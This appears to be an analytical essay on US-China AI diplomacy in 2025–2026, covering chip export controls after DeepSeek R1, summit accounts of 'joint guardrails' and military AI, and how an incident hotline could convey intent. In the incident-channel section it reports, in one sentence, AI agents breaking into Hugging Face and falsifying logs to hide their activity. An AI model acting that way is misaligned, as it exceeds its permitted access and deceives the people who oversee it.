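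The two sides could agree on everything R1 achieved and still disagree about the controls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese laboratory has 10,000 chips and an American one has 100,000. The Chinese laboratory finds a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result, publishes it, and the American laboratory copies it. The Chinese laboratory can now do what used to take 20,000 chips, and the American one what used to take 200,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so the method hasn't weakened the controls if they were meant to preserve a lead. But if they were meant to keep China from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as a model good enough to help with serious cyberattacks, they are now much less effective.

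Nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. If it would have released R1 a year earlier, then the chip export controls had slowed it down, even though R1 made them look useless.

After DeepSeek, American controls on chip exports to China tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It let those sales resume in July, and in December it also allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Trade bargaining and Nvidia's lobbying may explain these changes just as well as anything officials learned from DeepSeek.

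R1 was much weaker evidence about Beijing's aims than about Chinese capabilities, since a private company could have produced it whatever Beijing wanted. In January 2025, an official who had thought Chinese laboratories were years behind had good reason to revise that estimate, but little reason to become more confident that the Chinese state was running a crash programme.

Washington learned more about China's aims from the H200 offer. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders because China was trying to develop its own chips. A government racing to AGI would presumably buy every good chip it could, even while building a domestic industry. If Bessent is right, Beijing cares enough about self-reliance to accept slower progress in AI.

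Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies were renting better chips in foreign data centres, a practice that Washington moved to restrict that same week. Bessent was also defending the administration's export policy, so he had a reason to play down the sales. His conclusion was about capability, since he thought China's chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

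### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that officials should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the talks planned for that month would be the first on AI between the two governments under the Trump administration.

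Before the talks began, Chinese commentators and Trump each attributed the other country's interest in AI safety to fear of losing. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the meeting because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. After the September summit, Trump told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither explanation allows for the possibility that the other government was simply frightened of the technology. The Chinese commentators weren't officials, though, and Trump was talking to the press, so these remarks are only a rough guide to what either government believed.

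Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI and didn't describe what the two men discussed. China's Commerce Ministry later said they had exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits, and that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Negotiators who are also bargaining over tariffs have a reason to exaggerate or hide their concerns about AI, which makes it harder to learn about intentions from the talks.

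Trump then hosted Xi in Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed all three but used the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence".

The fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. This is a minor but documented case of the American account of an agreement going further than the Chinese one.

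It is hard to tell how much Trump and Xi learned from each other. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan quotes Trump as saying both that they had talked at length about superintelligence and that they hadn't spent much time on it. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Xi stressed in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

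The governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to China's Foreign Ministry that the new mechanism mostly followed American thinking, since it was limited to safety and warnings, while China had long favoured a broader, multilateral approach. Spokesman Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected this, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington.

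### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He came close to saying that talks could correct mistaken beliefs, but he didn't say which misunderstandings he had in mind.

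Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. On 20 November Trump said at the White House that superintelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The White House hadn't published its own readout when these reports appeared.

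| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Agreed, with another round by November | The same |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Limits on AI (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More cooperation, with AI under human control |
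| Military AI (November) | Humans take part in any military decision, according to Bessent | Nothing in writing |

The accounts agree on dates and procedures, where either government could easily contradict the other, but differ on what the leaders committed to. Trump and Xi may have reached a real but vague understanding in private, Trump may have overstated it, or Beijing may have preferred not to write it down. The September episode over "super intelligence" makes it reasonable to suspect overstatement, but it can't rule out the other explanations.

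The military agreement is the least certain. Bessent told CNBC that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule is much stricter than the second, which would let AI take minor actions autonomously. VOA reports that neither rule appeared in any written statement after the talks. Chinese officers judging how seriously to take the rules would also know that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

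Trump's public position changed between the two summits. In September he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in November he wanted guardrails and moderate regulation. But his new worry was about the technology, and his view of the contest with China seemed the same as before. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

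Bessent's public statements are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because he spoke shortly before the summit and again the day after. Before it, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said they would compete for supremacy while managing risks together. Afterwards, he said that the United States must stay ahead and that Chinese models were dangerous. He didn't say that anything he learned in Shenzhen had changed his view of China's aims, but a cabinet member explaining the president's policy probably wouldn't say so even if it had.

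The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each side could learn more about the other from that topic than from another exchange of views, because both would have to describe rules that outsiders can check.

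### What an incident channel can convey

If an AI agent running in an American data centre shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know within hours whether it was an attack. Kyle Chan told VOA that the incident channel would probably be for events like this, which cause serious physical or economic harm. Sisson divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent has also raised the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government. A government might therefore use the channel to say that criminals, not its own forces, were responsible.

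A guilty government could say that too. The message is more convincing if it includes something an attacker would want to withhold, such as a way to stop the agent. In this example, with invented figures, Beijing initially sees a 40 per cent chance that the shutdown was an attack.

| What Washington does | Chance if it was an accident | Chance if it was an attack | Beijing's new estimate of an attack |
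|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and explains how to stop the agent | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Calls but offers no help | 20% | 55% | 65% |
| Doesn't call | 10% | 40% | 73% |

In this example, an assurance without an offer of help makes Beijing more suspicious, because an honest government would usually have offered help. Silence makes Beijing more suspicious still, but only if Washington would normally have known about the accident. It might not have known, since agents built with OpenAI's models falsified logs to try to hide their activity when they broke into Hugging Face in July. If American officials missed so many accidents that they failed to call after half of them, silence would lower Beijing's estimate slightly, to 35 per cent.

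This is a good reason to take seriously a condition that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described to VOA. He said both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also thinks whether the channel survives a crisis depends on protecting sensitive information. Details that help stop an agent might reveal how it works, so even an honest government could hesitate to share them.

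As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even a channel that worked perfectly would reveal little about long-term aims. A call about the hospital might convince Beijing that Washington hadn't meant to attack it. The call would also reveal that an American laboratory had an agent capable of such an attack, which might alarm Beijing. But it wouldn't show whether the United States wanted lasting dominance in AI, because even a government with that ambition would want to avoid an accidental war and would therefore have good reason to report accidents honestly.

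### Why these cases can't show what changed beliefs

These events had no control group, so nobody can observe what officials in Washington would have believed in 2025 if they had never heard of DeepSeek, or what Trump would have said in November 2026 if he hadn't met Xi.

Too much else was also happening. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Trump had replaced the White House cyber director after a series of technology outages, which gave him a domestic reason to talk about guardrails. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and Qiushi published its warning about an intelligence explosion. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, criticised "closed and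 exclusive small circles", according to a translation of her remarks published by China News Service.

The chip rule could have made Chinese officials more suspicious of American aims that week, and the summit could have made them less so. Their suspicion could also have fallen because they decided that the rule came from Trump's subordinates and not from him. The Straits Times reported that officials in Beijing attributed the new controls to divisions inside the administration.

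Leaders are more likely to meet when both already want calmer relations, so a softer tone after a summit may come from that earlier change of mood rather than from the summit itself. Edelman's nuclear talks have a similar problem, since the officials most willing to join them may have been the least suspicious to begin with.

Both presidents also had reasons to sound agreeable whatever they believed. The political scientist James Chen said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the elections. Beijing wanted to prevent further controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) had similarly explained Xi's talk of stability in May as an attempt to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. A Chinese government that thought Washington was bent on containment would therefore have been at least as warm in Shenzhen as one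 that had stopped thinking so.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, so researchers could question the same officials before and after the meeting. They could also compare officials who took part in the talks with colleagues who didn't. Because governments choose whom to send, those colleagues would be a poor substitute for a random control group, but the comparison would at least show whether the participants had changed their minds.
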